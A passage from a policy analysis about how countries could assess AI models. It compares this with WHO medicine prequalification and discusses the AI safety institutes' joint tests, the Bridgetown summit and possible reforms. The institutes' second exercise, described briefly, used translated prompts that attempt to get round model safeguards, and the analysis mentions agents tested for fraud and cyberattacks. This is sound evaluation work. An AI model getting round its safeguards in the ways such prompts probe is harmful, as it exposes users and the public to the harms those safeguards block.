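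Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, doubt that even this consensus tells readers enough. They argue that the UN Panel has played down disagreement, though its mandate is to document it. The funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but the UN Panel gives no amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also object that the UN Panel warns about developers assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. The International AI Safety Report also relies heavily on developers' evidence, and a second synthesis of the same studies can't correct for that.

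### How WHO judges a named medicine

WHO began to "prequalify" medicines in 2001, at first mainly so that UN agencies could buy HIV, tuberculosis and malaria drugs of known quality. A manufacturer that wants a listing submits a dossier on the product's ingredients, manufacture and shelf life. For a generic medicine, the dossier includes a study showing that the body absorbs it in much the same way as the original. Assessors, many on loan from national regulators, examine the data and send the company questions.

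WHO's inspectors then visit the factory and, where necessary, the laboratory that ran the study. If the inspectors and assessors are satisfied, WHO adds the product and its manufacturing site to a public list and publishes a summary of its reasons. The company must report later changes to the product or its manufacture, and WHO can remove the product from the list. In 2004 WHO removed several generic HIV medicines after inspectors found problems with the studies behind them.

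Each country still has to register a listed medicine before anyone can sell it there. Under a collaborative procedure, WHO shares its confidential assessment with a national regulator if the manufacturer agrees. The regulator makes the final decision, and aims to do so within 90 days. A regulator with five pharmacists can't inspect factories on another continent, but it can avoid most of the work by reading the inspectors' findings and checking that the product on offer is the one WHO examined.

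WHO has said that prequalification can take as little as three months if the company's data are complete and satisfactory. Many companies have to answer several rounds of questions, and the process then often takes more than a year. A separate emergency procedure, which accepts less complete data, can be faster. WHO listed the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine on 31 December 2020, 29 days after the UK became the first country to authorise it.

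### Why an AI model is harder to list than a medicine

The UN Panel writes that without rigorous third-party assessment like that in the pharmaceutical and aircraft industries, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. But WHO's list of medicines is possible because medicines have several properties that most AI services lack.

If the factory follows the approved process, every tablet has the same composition as the one WHO assessed. The developer of a hosted model, however, can change it overnight, and the supplier can change the instructions and filters around it, without the ministry noticing. Open-weight models are more like tablets. A ministry that downloads one can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that it is the exact version somebody tested, although it must still check whatever it builds around the model.

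A medicine also has a defined use. WHO can judge a malaria drug by whether it treats malaria, but people use the same chatbot for homework, tax returns and advice about chest pain. A verdict that covered every use would be either meaningless or so strict that no model could pass. A malaria drug works much the same way from country to country, but an AI assistant that is safe in Spanish may be dangerous in Yoruba.

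Then there is the time an assessment would take. Suppose a developer sells a version for *S* months, and the assessment and national registration take *A* months altogether. The listing is useful for a share of the version's life equal to

(*S* − *A*)/*S*

If a version is on sale for 18 months, a three-month assessment followed by three months of registration leaves 12 of those months. If the assessment takes a year, only three months are left, and by then the ministry could probably buy something better.

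An international body could still list a narrow combination, such as one version of an assistant, with fixed filters, for looking up clinic guidelines in Swahili. The UN Panel gives this idea some support, noting that AI built for a specific task, such as diagnosis, is easier to govern than general-purpose AI and fits within existing health regulation. The listing would lapse if the supplier changed the version. Developers would reasonably object that they update models partly to repair safeguards, so the body would also need a quick way to approve small changes.

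Developers would also need a reason to apply. Drug companies accept WHO's inspections because big international buyers, such as UNICEF, want prequalified products. A single ministry with 400 clinics has no such power over an AI developer, but twenty ministries might have it if they promised to buy only listed assistants.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to testing models on behalf of several countries. It started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made things up when answering from a given text.

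The second exercise, which the institutes published in June 2025, is the most relevant to a ministry. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied with the language and the type of harm. A ministry that uses one AI to mark another should therefore have people check a sample in each language.

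Although the exercise was large, it had only about 120 prompts for each type of harm in each language, if the prompts were spread evenly. A 20% failure rate on 120 prompts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to find a serious weakness in Swahili, but not to choose between two fairly similar models.

In a third exercise in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyberattacks. The models included closed ones this time. The institutes focused on how to run such tests, and warned against treating the results as a measure of what the models could do.

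A ministry can therefore learn more from these exercises about how to test a model than about which one to buy. Those lessons are still valuable because the choice of translator, marker and settings can change a result as much as the choice of model. Nobody is obliged to repeat the Swahili test when a new model comes out. The UN Panel lists the network among several forums for dialogue on AI and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

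### What came out of Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that his proposal includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for every country to put these into practice.

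Two of the proposals are directly relevant to ministries that cannot test models. One is to make assessments comparable, with common terminology, so that an official in Barbados can compare a Kenyan result with a Korean one. The other is to build the capacity to test AI in local conditions. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres said that a UN-supported network for building AI capacity now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and that he had proposed a global fund to support such work. A centre of excellence is not necessarily a testing laboratory, and the reports from the summit give no amount for the fund.

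The summit's organisers did not seek a binding agreement. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that the framework would not mean uniform global regulation and that countries would make different choices (*Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety*). He called Barbados the starting point. The next opportunities to advance the proposal are the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, the Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to promote it at all three.

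Countries need local capacity to act on findings. A country without a team that responds to computer security incidents could receive a fully comparable assessment of a model's hacking ability and have nobody to act on it. High-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited and Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported.

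Some leaders wanted more leverage over developers. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have an off switch for the company's models. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If enough large markets imposed such a condition, it could give developers a reason to submit to testing, as UNICEF's orders do for drug companies.

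### Four possible reforms

Governments could make international findings faster or more specific in at least four ways, which differ in what they require and how much disagreement they would provoke:

| Reform | Access | Money | Consent | Possible cost in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent updates | Published research only | More time from writers and reviewers | The Chair and willing reviewers | Small, though some countries may stop commenting |
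| Continuously revised online edition | Published research only | Permanent editors | Agreement on who may change what | Moderate, because countries would have commented on an older text |
| Annex of model test results | None for published results; developers' cooperation for unreleased models | Little to compile, a lot to test | Governments behind the Report; developers for new tests | High, if countries see it as a ranking |
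| Regional testing centres | Ordinary accounts or downloaded models for most language tests | Staff and computing for many years | Host governments and, for tests before release, developers | Low at first, higher if centres contradict each other |

More frequent updates are the easiest to arrange, since the Key Updates set a precedent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each of the UN Panel's working groups publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. The main constraint is the reviewers' time. An official in a small ministry who needs a week to read and comment on a draft may manage one draft a year but probably not six. The documents would be more current, but a larger share of the comments would come from countries with large staffs.

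A continuously revised edition would be even more current, and the UN Panel has already promised to keep updating its preliminary report through the year. But an official who cites such a text in March needs to be able to find the same words in June, so every change would need a date and old versions would have to stay online. Getting the consent of the Report's advisory panel would be harder, because the panel cannot meet about each new sentence.

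One solution would be for the International AI Safety Report to update its measurements between full editions and leave judgments about risk until the next one. It could also mark any statement that events had made out of date. In August 2026, for example, a dated warning beside the statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack would have taken an afternoon to write and would have been more useful to a ministry than many new chapters.

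An annex of test results could take little work to produce if it only compiled published results. Each line would give the model's version, its settings, the language, the tester, the number of attempts and the result, without a verdict. Mythos Preview would need two lines for the same attack simulation, because UK AISI tested two versions. If nobody had tested a model in Swahili, the annex should record that, or readers would assume that testing had found no problems.

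New tests for the annex would be much harder to arrange. Testing a model before its release would require the developer's consent and perhaps, judging by the White House's intervention in September 2026, its government's. Even a table compiled from existing results would tempt newspapers to announce winners. A country whose leading developer came last might then withdraw its nominee from the advisory panel, and the rest of the Report would lose a reviewer over a table it doesn't need. It would be safer for the safety institutes' network to publish the annex separately. The Report could then refer to it without the panel having to approve each score.

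Regional centres would be most useful to a ministry like the one with 400 clinics, because they could answer its questions in its own language. Suppose a centre asks an assistant 1,000 questions and two clinicians each spend three minutes marking every answer. The marking takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's work. If five countries that share the language split the work equally, each contributes 20 hours. This kind of test needs only ordinary access to the assistant, but testing for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards switched off requires more.

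The centres would still need money every year, because each important new version of a model would require another test. A single large grant for a building and a launch would be a poor way to fund them. They would also need protection from local pressure, since a centre may hesitate to publish a bad result about a developer that has just signed a contract with its host government.

Rival groups of countries may also build separate systems. In September 2026 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, called on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia, to set up its own international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Such a mechanism could include countries that the safety institutes' network has left out. It could also mean that the same model gets two sets of results, from testers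 who used different questions and settings. A supplier would then advertise the better one.
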